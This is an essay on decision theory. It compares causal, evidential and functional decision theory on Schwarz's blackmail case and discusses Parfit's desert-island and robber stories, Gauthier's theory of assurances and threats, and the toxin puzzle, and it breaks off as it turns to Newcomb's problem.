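# Can a decision rule undermine itself by attracting blackmail or punishment?

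## Two ways to score a decision rule

A decision rule, which many writers call a decision theory, is a general method for choosing what to do based on an agent's beliefs and aims. Philosophers usually compare rules by the choices they recommend in the same problem. This comparison omits the way other people may treat an agent differently if they can tell which rule the agent follows. For example, someone known for paying blackmailers can expect more blackmail. Philosophers disagree about whether such effects count against a rule as an account of rational choice, or only against being the kind of agent who follows it.

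Wolfgang Schwarz gives an example in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Stormy has found out about an indiscretion of Donald's and can demand hush money. If Donald refuses and exposes her as a blackmailer, his indiscretion also becomes public, and both of them suffer. Donald would do better to pay. Stormy can work this out, so she has a reason to threaten him. If Donald were the sort of person who would rather expose them both than pay, and Stormy knew it, she would leave him alone.

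Schwarz adds two stipulations that rule out easy answers. Stormy is extremely reliable at judging how people will react, but she can err, so she may blackmail even a man who would refuse. And Donald is certain that nothing like this will happen to him again, so he can't justify refusing as a way to build a reputation. In the starkest version, Stormy demands a single payment of one dollar, and exposure would ruin Donald.

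Stormy responds to Donald's disposition. A disposition is a standing tendency to act in a certain way, which others may detect before the agent acts. Stormy is a predictor, someone who reliably forecasts an agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses. The requirements for being a predictor are modest. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe a predictor as someone who builds a representation of the agent, which can be a computer simulation, a mental model or some notes on scratch paper. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that ordinary statistical patterns in facts such as a person's age, course grades and place of birth could make predictions accurate enough for the leading decision rules to recommend different actions.

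### Three rules and one threat

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects it expects to be best. The agent considers each available act in turn, letting everything causally downstream of the act change and holding the rest of the world fixed. In symbols, the agent picks the act *a* with the highest E(U | do(*a*), *x*), where U is utility (how well things go by the agent's own aims), *x* is what the agent has observed, and "do" marks an intervention on the act. Once Stormy has made her demand, nothing Donald does can cause her not to have made it, so if he follows CDT, he compares the price with ruin and pays.

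Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news to learn they had done. EDT scores an act by E(U | *a*, *x*), an ordinary conditional expectation, so an act can get credit for being a sign of something good that it does not cause. Defenders of the two rules have argued over that difference since 1969 and, in Neal's judgement, have not reached a consensus. Donald pays under EDT too, because he already knows about the demand, and given that knowledge, the news that he paid is better than the news that he refused.

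Functional decision theory (FDT) is the rule of choosing as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure everywhere that anyone runs or predicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed it, and Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, put the case for it in a philosophy journal. The intervention moves from the physical act to the procedure's output: the agent maximises E(U | do(FDT(*x*) = *a*)), leaving aside some bookkeeping about the agent's model of the world. Donald now imagines that the procedure he is running returns "refuse" when a demand arrives. Stormy has modelled that procedure, so in the imagined world she probably foresaw the refusal and never made a demand. That world looks better to him than one in which he pays, and so he refuses, with the demand in front of him. (How unreliable Stormy would have to be before he paid after all is a matter of arithmetic,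 which comes with the blackmail cases.)

A fixed procedure can give only one output for a fixed input, and FDT has no general method for working out what else would be different if the procedure gave another. Yudkowsky and Soares list this as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory, and Schwarz considers it a serious fault. Donald's case doesn't require a solution, since it is clear enough that Stormy's forecast tracks his procedure.

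### The two scores

According to Schwarz, whether Donald does better as someone who pays or someone who refuses depends on how one measures success. Among people who actually face the demand, those who follow CDT and pay do much better than those who follow FDT and refuse. But people known to follow FDT seldom face the demand, and Schwarz agrees that it can make sense to count that too.

We can state the difference exactly with two formulas, each a sum over all the situations under consideration. Let *s* be a situation as it is when the agent has to choose, and let *u*(*r*, *s*) be the payoff, judged by the agent's own aims, that a follower of rule *r* can expect in *s*.

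Fixed-situation score: F(*r*) = Σ P(*s*) × *u*(*r*, *s*)

Lifetime score: L(*r*) = Σ P(*s* | *r*) × *u*(*r*, *s*)

Every rule is evaluated on the same mix of situations in the fixed-situation score, however those situations arose, whereas in the lifetime score the mix depends on the rule. The two scores can rank a pair of rules in opposite orders. Suppose that a person loses 10 by paying Stormy, 100 by being exposed, and nothing if never threatened. For the fixed-situation score, suppose that everyone has a 50% chance of being threatened. For the lifetime score, suppose that Stormy threatens 90% of payers and, by mistake, 1% of refusers.

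| | Rule that pays | Rule that refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed-situation score | 0.5 × (−10) = −5 | 0.5 × (−100) = −50 |
| Lifetime score | 0.9 × (−10) = −9 | 0.01 × (−100) = −1 |

The payer does better by 45 in the first line and worse by 8 in the second. The figure of 0.5 is arbitrary, but any positive chance of a threat would give the same ranking in the first line, because the payer does better under threat and equally well otherwise. The ranking in the second line depends on the numbers, since the refuser comes out ahead only if refusing cuts the chance of a threat by more than a factor of ten, which is the ratio between the two losses.

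One can also split the payer's lifetime deficit of 8 into two parts. In the refuser's circumstances, with a 1% chance of a threat, the payer would do better than the refuser by 0.01 × 90 = 0.9. In the payer's real circumstances, the extra threats make the payer lose a further 0.89 × 10 = 8.9. The payer therefore chooses better but has worse options. Starting from the payer's circumstances changes the sizes of the two parts but not their signs. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, draws the underlying distinction in words, between doing well because of one's opportunities and doing well because of one's decisions.

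The conditional probability P(*s* | *r*) should be the chance of meeting *s* that results from having rule *r*, not a mere correlation between them. If followers of CDT happened to live in towns with more blackmailers, that would not count against CDT. Schwarz similarly allows the wider measure only for effects of the agent's own dispositions.

The fixed-situation score also has a weakness, because it depends on when the situation begins. I described *s* as beginning when Donald must choose, after Stormy has made the threat. If it begins earlier, while Stormy is still assessing him, everyone starts in the same situation, and the payer can expect −9 from it and the refuser −1. The fixed-situation score is then the same as the lifetime score. Much of the disagreement between followers of CDT and FDT is about which starting point is right, and the formulas can't determine that.

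Neither score is neutral between CDT and FDT. CDT is close to a recipe for a high fixed-situation score, since its follower takes the past as given and picks the best act from there. FDT is, more loosely, an attempt at a high lifetime score. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar complaint about the usual argument for CDT, which is that one act beats another when we hold everything else constant. They think this only restates CDT's own way of comparing acts. On the other side, Schwarz, in a January 2019 comment under his post, proposed judging rules by how well they do over a broad range of choices, regardless of how an agent came to face them. He thought that selfish followers of CDT would generally do better on that test, but admitted that he could not prove it was the better test.

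Schwarz was replying to a reader who objected that some of the problems in such a range cannot occur. If Stormy never errs, no refuser receives a demand, and it seems odd to give refusers a lower score for how they would handle one. Schwarz answered that he had meant predictors who sometimes err. This answers the objection as stated, but a weaker form of it remains, because the fixed-situation score in the table above counts a refuser's loss under threat as if it happened fifty times as often as it does.

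Writers on decision theory often don't make clear which score they mean. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, criticizes authors for declaring one theory better than another without defining good performance, and gives examples from both defenders and critics of CDT. William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues more narrowly that "amount of utility achieved", the test Yudkowsky and Soares rely on most, is underspecified.

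Sjölander's remedy is to take the position of a policy-maker who could set a whole population's decision rule, for instance through education. The measure is E(U(*d*)), the average utility that would result if everyone's rule were *d*. It is similar to the lifetime score, but it evaluates a change to everyone's rule at once rather than to one agent's. Sjölander then proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT on this measure if the agents' relevant beliefs are correct and a rule affects utility only through the act it leads to.

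The second assumption is the one that matters for Donald. If a rule affects only the agent's act, it doesn't affect which situations the agent meets, so P(*s* | *r*) is the same for every *r* and the two scores coincide. Sjölander points out that the assumption can fail in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor decides how much money to put in a box by forecasting whether the agent will be greedy. It fails for Donald in the same way, because his rule affects whether Stormy threatens him, and the threat leaves him worse off whatever he then chooses.

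### Bad to have, bad to install, wrong

Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, named this kind of failure. A theory that gives people certain aims is *indirectly individually self-defeating* when trying to achieve those aims makes a person achieve them less well on the whole. Parfit's target was the Self-interest Theory, on which each person's supremely rational aim is that their own life go as well as possible, but the definition also applies to decision rules. He applies the definition to particular people over particular periods, so CDT might be self-defeating for Donald while Stormy is around to blackmail him, but not for a hermit.

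Parfit separates two ways in which this can happen. In the first, the harm comes from the person's acts. A man who steals whenever he thinks he can get away with it may often be mistaken and end up in prison. Parfit sets such cases aside because the fault lies in the man's incompetence. In the second, which is the kind worth discussing, a person never picks the worse of the available acts but still does worse overall because of the disposition itself. Donald the payer is an example. He takes the better of his two options each time Stormy threatens him, but he does worse overall because he is disposed to pay. A *self-undermining rule*, then, is one whose adoption makes its follower do worse by the follower's own aims, so that some other rule open to the follower has a higher lifetime score.

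Suppose that CDT is self-undermining for Donald. Someone might have any of three claims in mind in saying that this is bad for CDT:

- It is bad for Donald to have this rule.
- Anyone able to choose Donald's rule, including Donald himself at an earlier date, should not install this one.
- The rule is wrong about what Donald should do once Stormy has threatened him.

The lifetime score bears directly on whether the rule is bad to have, but whether to install it is a further question, because replacing the rule may not be the best repair. Schwarz suggests changing what Donald cares about instead. If Donald were proud enough to prefer ruining both himself and Stormy to submitting, he would refuse her while still following CDT. An engineer designing an agent would have to weigh that option against a change of rule, taking into account the other situations the agent is likely to face.

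The dispute is over whether either of these practical claims supports the claim that the rule is wrong. Parfit says neither does, because it can be rational to make yourself disposed to act in some way and still irrational to act that way when the time comes. Schwarz argues similarly about Donald. He grants that purely selfish agents in a world like ours might do better over their lifetimes if they followed FDT. But he still thinks it would be insane for Donald to refuse to pay the dollar, because by then Donald can no longer choose a life without the threat.

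Yudkowsky and Soares think the practical claims do bear on the theoretical one. They expect the correct theory to recommend its own use, but a follower of CDT who sees a blackmailer coming would pay to be bound in advance to refuse. They also find it strange that we would want to hide the true account of rationality from people we love, in case they adopted it and did worse. I think this has some force, but it assumes that a theory of rational choice should be judged by how well its followers do overall, which Parfit and Schwarz reject.

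However, Yudkowsky and Soares don't apply the premise to every problem. They would call a problem unfair if someone in it punished people simply for following FDT, and they would draw no conclusion about FDT from it. So both sides accept that a rule can have a poor lifetime score in some environment and still be right about what to do. They disagree about whether CDT's poor score in a world with Stormy is such a case.

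## Parfit's desert island: when a theory tells you to stop believing it

Parfit's claim that a rule can be bad to have and still be right rests largely on two stories in *Reasons and Persons*, one about an armed robber and one about a desert island. Both test the Self-interest Theory (S), under which the rational act is the one with the greatest expected benefit for the agent. Unlike CDT, S prescribes an aim, but the two theories agree about both stories when the agent has that aim. So if Parfit's defence of S works, it should work for CDT too.

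### The robber and the drug

The first story borrows an idea from Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied threats and bargaining. A man breaks into a house and hears the owner calling the police, who will need at least fifteen minutes to arrive. He threatens to shoot the owner's children one by one unless the owner opens a safe full of gold within five minutes. Handing over the gold would not make the family safe. They could describe the robber's car to the police, so he would have a reason to kill them all before driving away. Refusing looks just as bad, because he would probably shoot one child to prove he was serious.

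The owner has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he drinks it. Soon he reels about the room, telling the robber that he loves his children and wants them killed. When the robber tortures him, he cries out in agony and asks for more. Threats can no longer make him open the safe. He also seems unlikely to write down a number plate, so the robber has less reason to kill him, and the robber's best option is to run.

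Parfit thinks that any plausible theory of rationality would approve of taking the drug. But the owner acts irrationally under its influence, and he might hurt himself or his children before it wears off. Parfit calls this *rational irrationality*. He uses it against a principle he labels (G1): if it is rational to give yourself a motive and would be irrational to lose it, then it can't be irrational to act on it. It would be irrational for the owner to sober up while the robber is in the house, but his ravings are still irrational.

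It follows that a person can be unable to avoid acting irrationally. The owner would be irrational not to take the drug, but if he takes it, he will then act irrationally. Parfit does not consider this implication a fault in a theory, and he thinks ordinary life contains milder examples. He describes a writer, Kate, who cares so much about her books that she sometimes works herself into exhaustion and depression. She would be happier if she worked a little less, but she would only do so if she cared much less about the books. Her work would then bore her, which would be worse for her.

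One weakness of the robber story is that the drugged owner hardly makes choices. Someone could accept everything Parfit says about him and still think a clear-headed person who acts on a useful disposition acts rationally. The island story is about such a person.

### Why it pays to ignore threats

Suppose I tell you that I will do X unless you do Y. Parfit calls this a warning if doing X would hurt only you, and a threat if it would hurt me as well. Stormy's demand is a threat in this sense, because exposing Donald would hurt her too.

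A purely self-interested person has no reason to carry out a threat that has failed. Parfit calls people *never self-denying* if they never do what they believe will be worse for them. In a population of such people who are also *transparent*, meaning that they can't hide their dispositions from each other, nobody can make a believable threat. If one of them became a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out his threats even when doing so is worse for him, the others would believe his threats and give in. He could demand the largest share of the benefits of any joint project by threatening not to take part. He could even threaten to destroy everyone, himself included, unless the rest became his slaves.

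Parfit's answer is to become a threat-ignorer, someone who always ignores threats even when doing so is worse for them. A threat-fulfiller still considers his own interests when deciding whether to *make* a threat. If he can see that the other person will ignore it, he won't make it, because he would end up carrying it out and making himself worse off. This defence doesn't work against warnings, because someone who loses nothing by doing what he warns of has no such reason to hold back.

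Transparency creates a similar problem with promises. A man's car breaks down in a desert at midnight, and he offers the only other driver a large reward, payable at his house, for a lift home. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, and he is never self-denying, so he won't pay. The man can't lie convincingly, so the driver knows this and leaves him there. He can't solve the problem by deciding to pay, because he can't decide to do something he knows he won't do. Parfit concludes that transparent people would probably do best as trustworthy threat-ignorers, who keep their promises and ignore threats even when doing so is worse for them.

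### The coconut

In Parfit's story "My Slavery", two transparent and never self-denying people share a desert island. One of them, the master, becomes a threat-fulfiller. He has a bomb that could blow up the island, and he makes the other man work for him by regularly threatening to use it. Killing the master would not help, because the bomb explodes unless he regularly dials a secret number. The only limit on his power is that he must leave the slave with a life worth living, because otherwise the slave would have nothing to lose by refusing.

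The slave can free himself by becoming, visibly, a threat-ignorer. Parfit notes that the master has foolishly failed to threaten in advance that he would take no notice of such a change. (Which side commits itself first matters a great deal, and the case of two machines takes that up.) The argument then runs as follows:

1. According to S, the slave should do whatever has the greatest expected benefit for him.
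2. Becoming a threat-ignorer would almost certainly end his slavery, at a small risk that the master threatens him anyway. So S implies that he should become one.
3. Suppose that he can only do this by coming to believe that ignoring threats is always rational. Then S implies that he should make himself believe it, although the belief contradicts S.
4. He succeeds, and the master stops threatening him. Then one day the master forgets for a moment that the slave has changed, and says that he will blow them both up unless the slave hands over a coconut he has just picked.
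5. The slave knows that the master always carries out his threats. But he now believes that ignoring threats is rational, so he keeps the coconut, and the bomb kills them both.
6. His refusal was irrational, even though it was rational for him to acquire the belief that led to it.

Some invented numbers illustrate the gap between steps 2 and 6. Suppose the slave has forty years left to live, and a year is worth 1 to him in slavery and 10 in freedom. Staying a slave is then worth 40 and freedom 400. Even if any slip by the master would come on the first day, becoming a threat-ignorer would have a better expected lifetime score than remaining never self-denying, as long as the chance of a slip was below 90%. But once the master has slipped, the slave gets nothing if he refuses, so he does better to hand over the coconut and live out the rest of his life.

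Parfit criticizes the slave's act because it is disastrous for the slave and better for no one. But he doesn't say that the slave is an irrational person. The slave is "rationally irrational", because he acts on a belief that he had good reason to acquire.

He concludes that we should reject this principle:

- **(G2)** If it is rational for someone to make himself believe that acting in some way is rational, then it is rational for him to act in that way.

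He also rejects a principle that people need if they want to use S to support a belief that conflicts with it:

- **(G3)** If a false theory about rationality tells us to make ourselves have a belief, this supports the belief.

S may imply that we should believe it is rational to keep promises even when doing so is worse for us, but this doesn't show that the belief is true. If it is true, S is false, and the argument uses what a false theory implies we should believe as evidence. A false theory could equally imply that we should believe the Earth is flat.

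If everyone would do better by not believing S, then S implies that everyone should try to stop believing it. Parfit calls such a theory *self-effacing*, and he denies that this is an objection to it, since a false belief can be useful, even one about rationality. He admits that the truth would then be "depressingly convoluted". People who wanted to change their minds for their own good might have to hire hypnotists, who would also have to make them forget the hypnosis, because it is hard to keep a belief while remembering that you acquired it only because it was useful. He thinks we can hope that the truth is simpler, but have no grounds for assuming that it is.

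### Gauthier's opposing view

The philosopher David Gauthier wanted to show that it is rational to keep our agreements even when breaking them would be better for us. He proposed that we should try to benefit ourselves through our dispositions rather than through each separate act. On his view, a disposition is rational if we can expect having it to be best for us, and an act is rational if it results from such a disposition. People who can partly tell what our dispositions are will make agreements with us only if we are trustworthy. Trustworthiness therefore benefits us, which makes it rational to keep our word.

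The same reasoning seems to make it rational for the slave to keep the coconut. Gauthier at first accepted this, and wrote of Parfit's example, "We are unmoved". He later changed his mind. Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, a reply that he completed in 1994, distinguishes three versions of Gauthier's view:

- **(A)** It is rational to act on a disposition if we acquired it because we reasonably believed that it would make our lives go better.
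- **(B)** It is rational to act on a disposition if we now have reason to believe that acquiring it made our lives go better.
- **(C)** It is rational to act on a disposition if we have reason to believe that having it is making our lives go better at the time.

Under version (A), only the reasons the slave had when he became a threat-ignorer matter. They were good reasons, so he should keep the coconut and die. Gauthier moved to (B) to escape this result. (B) no longer supports acting on the disposition once the fatal threat comes, because the slave then learns that acquiring it has turned out badly.

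Parfit then changes the example. Suppose the slave knows that he would have died some time ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer, perhaps by obeying a fatal order. Acquiring the disposition has then made his life go better overall, even if it kills him today, and (B) implies that he should refuse the master and die. Parfit also adds a rescue party that has just landed on the beach, so the slave will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. This answers the objection that he loses little by dying if the alternative is slavery. It is hard to see why he should give up his life and freedom out of loyalty to a disposition because it once saved him. Honouring a commitment makes some sense when we owe something to a person who trusted us, but the slave owes the master nothing.

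Parfit thinks that this example should lead Gauthier to adopt (C). The disposition is now disastrous, so (C) gives the slave no reason to act on it. But (C) also undermines the argument about promises. Being trustworthy benefits us while we are negotiating an agreement. Later, when we could break it quickly and in secret, we would do better to lose our trustworthiness just long enough to break it. Unless we are negotiating something else at that moment, (C) implies that breaking the promise is rational, which Gauthier wanted to deny.

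Gauthier might reply that a trustworthy person is unable to break a promise, and can't be irrational for failing to do the impossible. Parfit answers that if the slave's disposition is so strong that he can't bring himself to hand over the coconut while the rescuers wait, that might excuse him, but it would not make his death a rational choice. Gauthier had in effect conceded this when he gave up (A).

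A modified robber case is a problem for all three versions. Gauthier had argued that the drugged owner's acts were rational on any view, because they convinced the robber that threats were useless. So Parfit supposes that the robber watches the owner take the drug and already knows what it does. The owner's behaviour now has no good effects. He beats his children because he loves them, and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Being in this state still makes him better off, so on Gauthier's view these acts are rational, provided that the harm they do doesn't outweigh the benefit of the drug. This seems to me the most damaging example, since the owner is no longer even trying to achieve his aims. Gauthier responded that our ordinary ideas about rationality are sometimes mistaken and that "rational" is a technical term in this debate. Parfit replied that he was using the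 word in its ordinary sense, and that a mere stipulation would make Gauthier's view trivial.

### Can a theory support its rival?

Gauthier originally argued for his view by starting from S. It would be better for us to believe his view than to believe S, so S implies that we should believe his view instead. Gauthier concluded from this that his view was true.

In a letter to Parfit, Shelly Kagan objected that this argument fails whether S is true or false. If S is true, Gauthier's view is false, because the two are incompatible. If S is false, it doesn't matter what S implies we should believe. Parfit had used much the same dilemma in his book against people who tried to derive the rationality of promise-keeping from S.

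Gauthier later dropped S as a premise and argued directly from the benefits of accepting his view. According to Parfit, this confuses practical reasons for having a belief with evidence that the belief is true. To get from one to the other, Gauthier would need a further principle, (D), that a belief about rationality is true if it is in our interests to hold it. But Gauthier had imagined a demon who rewards people for false beliefs about rationality, and had agreed that the rewards wouldn't make those beliefs true. Parfit adds that the demon might reward people for believing that an act is rational only if the agent is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. Different people might also benefit from contradictory beliefs, which couldn't all be true.

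Gauthier also had an argument from nuclear deterrence. A country might avoid attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, even though retaliation would only add to the harm. David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, sets out the apparent paradox that it may be right to form this intention and wrong to fulfil it. Gauthier thought that we can't accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. Parfit sides with Lewis, arguing that the policy doesn't need the actions, since nobody retaliates if deterrence works. The intention protects the country, and any retaliation would be an unwelcome side effect of having it. In the same way, the slave's readiness to refuse frees him, and his actual refusal over the coconut contributes nothing.

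The last of Gauthier's arguments comes closest to the dispute over CDT and FDT. He objected to S because it implies that being rational could be a curse. But he admitted that even on his own view, reasoning well about ordinary facts could be a curse if someone rewarded people for reasoning badly, and he thought no theory could avoid this. Parfit replies that a theory could easily avoid it by counting any reasoning as rational if it is in our interests. That would not improve the theory, because crazy reasoning doesn't become rational when it benefits us. Any virtue can be a disadvantage in a sufficiently odd environment, so doing badly somewhere can't by itself refute a rule. Doing badly in some environments might still count more against a rule than doing badly in others, and this is where Yudkowsky and Soares would want to resist.

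### Assurances, and a poison worth drinking

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) gives up part of his earlier position and defends the rest in a new way. He now assesses the rationality of *deliberative procedures*, or ways of making up one's mind. A procedure is rational if using it makes one's life go as well as possible, counting both the acts it selects and the acts it makes possible. An act is rational if a rational procedure supports it.

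His main example is a farmer whose crops will ripen a week before his neighbour's. Both would gain if they brought in the two harvests together. But the farmer is about to sell his land and retire to Florida, so once the neighbour has helped him, he has nothing to gain by helping in return. If he decides act by act, he knows he won't help, and since he is a poor liar, the neighbour knows it too. Both then harvest alone. If the farmer deliberates in a way that lets him keep his word, he can sincerely offer his help, and he ends up better off even after helping with the neighbour's harvest.

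He shouldn't keep every promise, though. Gauthier's rule is roughly that it is rational to honour an assurance if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never given one, even if a different assurance would have been better for you. Someone who offers $100 for an object that the seller would have sold for $50 should still pay the $100 if the object is worth that much to them. Otherwise sellers would have to worry that buyers might back out whenever they decided they had offered too much.

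This rule has a surprising consequence for a puzzle from Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you intend to drink it. The money will be in your account by ten in the morning, and you are free to change your mind after that. You may not hire a hypnotist to give you the intention or create an outside incentive, for example by paying a hitman to kill you if you don't drink.

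The money is harder to get than it looks, because tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink the toxin. Kavka thinks that an intention is a disposition to act based on reasons for acting, so you can't form this one just because you would be paid for having it. He compares intentions with beliefs, which we can't adopt at will either.

Gauthier says that you should drink. A day's illness with the million is better than neither, so drinking passes his test, and because you know that it will pass, you can form the intention. To support this, he imagines that the only way to convince the donor is to spend the night tied to a couch, with a tube that will pour the toxin into your mouth in the morning. Surely you would agree to that for a million dollars. So, he argues, it must be rational simply to decide to drink and save yourself the uncomfortable night.

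The comparison is weaker than it looks, because tying yourself down, or binding, fixes what will happen and leaves no decision to make. The fact that binding is worthwhile doesn't show what an unbound person should do in the afternoon, when the money is already in the bank. Ken Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, makes the related criticism that Gauthier's argument fails to rule out rational irrationality. It might be rational to get yourself to intend to drink the toxin and still irrational to drink it.

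### Why threats are different

Gauthier's 1994 rule is much less favorable to threats than to promises. Suppose two farmers share a lane to the public road and have always maintained it together. One proposes to stop helping, since he expects the other to keep the lane open anyway. The second farmer threatens to let it fall into disrepair, but the threat fails. Carrying it out would leave him without a usable lane, which is worse for him than maintaining the lane alone, as he would have done if he had never made the threat. Carrying it out is therefore irrational by Gauthier's rule. Since he can foresee this, he can't sincerely make the threat.

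Gauthier had once argued that a threat worth making is worth carrying out, provided that the odds were as good as they had seemed. He now thinks this ignores what the person learns when the threat fails, which is that making it was not to their advantage after all. The farmer learns nothing like this when his promise succeeds, because he gets the help he wanted from his neighbour. Gauthier accepts that his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence was mistaken.

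But he allows that a *policy* of making threats can be rational. A firm might retaliate whenever a competitor cuts prices. On one occasion retaliating may cost more than it brings in, even counting the effect on the firm's reputation. But the right comparison is with never having had the policy. If the firm has gained more from the policy over the years than it loses today, it is rational to retaliate today.

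Gauthier explains a limit to this with what he calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would bring utter disaster on the person carrying it out. No gains from the rest of the policy could make up for that, so a rational agent would not carry out such a threat and can't sincerely make it, however small the chance of having to follow through.

Some opportunities are therefore still out of reach, and Gauthier gives a numerical example. You get 5 if your neighbour doesn't help you. If he helps and you help him back, you have an 80% chance of getting 8 and a 20% chance of getting 0, so your expected score is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4. You would like to promise to help him back. But under Gauthier's rule you would break the promise in the unlucky case, where keeping it leaves you worse off than if you had never made it. Your neighbour gets 9 if he refuses to help, 10 if he helps and you help him back,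 and 0 if he helps and you don't. Because you would keep the promise only when you are lucky, his expected score from helping is 0.8 × 10 = 8. That is less than 9, so he refuses and you get 5.

Gauthier's own rule therefore undermines itself in this case, since a rule of keeping the promise whatever happens would have a higher lifetime score. Adopting a policy can narrow the gap by spreading the risk over many promises, but he grants that it doesn't close the gap completely. He concludes that no account of reasons can guarantee that a person who follows it will do as well as possible, judged from every point in their life.

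### Back to the island

Gauthier discusses the threatener only briefly. He suggests that a policy of making threats might never be rational if everyone were fully rational, because a rational person may respond to anyone inclined to threaten them with "a policy of threat resistance".

He doesn't test this on Parfit's island, where the results are awkward. Using the earlier numbers, suppose the fatal threat comes after five years of freedom. If the slave hands over the coconut, he goes back to slavery for his remaining thirty-five years, unless rescuers have arrived to free him. The table shows the value of his life from the day he became a threat-ignorer.

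| Situation when the threat comes | If he had never become a threat-ignorer | If he refuses and dies | If he hands over the coconut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rescuers | 40 | 50 | 85 |
| Rescuers have landed | 355 | 50 | 400 |
| Rescuers have landed, but he would have died on the first day without the policy | 0 | 50 | 400 |

Gauthier's test compares the first two columns of figures. If rescuers have landed and the policy never saved the slave's life, the policy has turned out badly, so he may give up the coconut. In the other two situations, the policy has done him more good than harm, and the test requires him to refuse and die. Version (B) and the 1994 rule both allow past benefits to justify a present disaster, which produces the result Parfit objected to in version (B).

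The slave also can't sincerely adopt a policy of ignoring every threat if he accepts Gauthier's test. He can foresee that the master might slip and threaten him on the first day. Refusing would then leave him with 0, compared with the 40 he could have had as a slave, so by Gauthier's test he should give in. Because the slave is transparent, the master can see that he hasn't adopted the policy, and goes on threatening him. The slave stays enslaved, although by taking a small risk he could have had a life worth ten times as much.

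MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, makes a similar complaint about deterrence. Imagine a leader whose enemy will attack unless she sincerely intends to retaliate. Following Gauthier's 1994 theory spares her the unlikely disaster of having to carry out her threat but exposes her to a nearly certain attack. If we judge theories by how well life goes for those who follow them, as Gauthier proposes, his older theory, which permitted such threats, seems to do better.

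MacIntosh also argues that neither of Gauthier's theories really supports keeping promises. Once the neighbour has helped with the harvest, the farmer gains nothing more from intending to help back. The way of deliberating that serves him best is then the one that lets him break his word. Gauthier's theories recommend whichever way of deliberating serves the agent best, so they now recommend that one, and the neighbour can foresee this. MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem, and it resembles Parfit's objection to (C). Gauthier replied in correspondence that an agent who would revert doesn't have the most advantageous way of deliberating. MacIntosh agrees, but thinks Gauthier hasn't described one that avoids the problem while the agent's desires stay the same.

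His third criticism is that the 1994 theory gives conflicting advice. The leader could deter the attack by having someone brainwash her into wanting revenge. The theory recommends this because it makes her life go better, but also forbids it because it would give her an intention the theory condemns. MacIntosh thinks the ordinary view, on which each act should serve one's aims, faces the same contradiction.

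I don't think Parfit's version of the ordinary view does. He holds that it can be rational to cause yourself to act irrationally, as when the owner takes the drug, so he can accept the brainwashing as a rational act that would lead to irrational ones. MacIntosh needs the further premise that one should never bring about an intention to do something irrational, and the robber case calls that premise into question.

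MacIntosh's own solution is to change what the agent wants. The leader, who starts out wanting to minimize all harm, should come to make an exception for the harm of carrying out a deterrent threat. If the threat fails, retaliating serves the desires she has by then, and she has no reason to revert to her old ones. Schwarz's suggestion that Donald would be safer if he were proud works in the same way. MacIntosh goes further and claims that a fully rational agent would need no brainwashing, because her desires would change by themselves when that was useful, much as beliefs change with evidence.

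On the island, this would mean that the slave comes to care more about defying threats than about staying alive, so refusing over the coconut would be the best way to get what he wants. But refusing would be rational only if rationality means serving whatever desires one has at the moment. Many people would say instead that the change of desires was useful and then killed him. MacIntosh reports that an editor of the journal took the argument to refute the idea that a life goes well when the person's desires are satisfied. He replies that no fixed standard of a good life could be an agent's aim in every such case without contradiction, but his reply relies on the charge of conflicting advice, which Parfit can avoid.

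### How much the coconut proves

I think Parfit's case against (G2) and (G3) succeeds. A belief about rationality can be false even if it is worth having, and neither Gauthier nor MacIntosh gives a reason to think otherwise. So we can't show that it is rational to ignore a threat just by showing that people who believe this do better.

Parfit mostly relies on our agreeing with him that the slave's refusal is irrational. It is irrational if we judge an act by what it brings about from that moment on, but someone who rejects that standard won't accept his description of the case as neutral. A follower of FDT would also keep the coconut if the master's threats depended closely enough on a forecast of what the slave would do, but not because believing in FDT is useful. So Parfit's argument doesn't refute FDT, although his example shows how much a follower of FDT might have to give up when a threatener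 makes a mistake.

I find Gauthier most persuasive on promises that have gone well. The farmer who helps his neighbour is better off than he would have been with no agreement, and unlike the slave, he isn't throwing his life away. Parfit can say that it was rational for the farmer to make himself trustworthy and that he now acts irrationally in keeping his word. This is consistent, but it means that a clear-headed farmer who accepts S and can't deceive anyone may have to stop believing the truth about rationality before anyone will help him with his crops. Parfit accepts this consequence. Gauthier took it as a sign that we had the wrong theory, but his replacement still leaves the farmer unable to make the riskier promise and the slave on the island with his master.

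## Newcomb's problem: does it count against a rule that its followers end up poor?

Well before Gauthier complained that rationality could be a curse, decision theorists were arguing about the same thing over Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You have two boxes in front of you. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Yesterday a highly reliable predictor forecast what you would do. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to one-box, and left it empty if she expected you to two-box. You know all of this, but not what she predicted.

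Nozick found two ways of reasoning about this problem that both seem valid, and Sjölander still presents it that way in 2026. The million is already in the box or it isn't, so taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more in either case. But if you take only the opaque box, the predictor has most likely foreseen that and put the million inside. Followers of CDT two-box because their choice can't cause the million to appear or vanish. Followers of EDT one-box because one-boxing is strong evidence that the million is there. Followers of FDT also one-box, because the predictor has modelled the procedure they are running.

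Suppose that the predictor is right 90% of the time about each kind of person. The average takings over many rounds are then:

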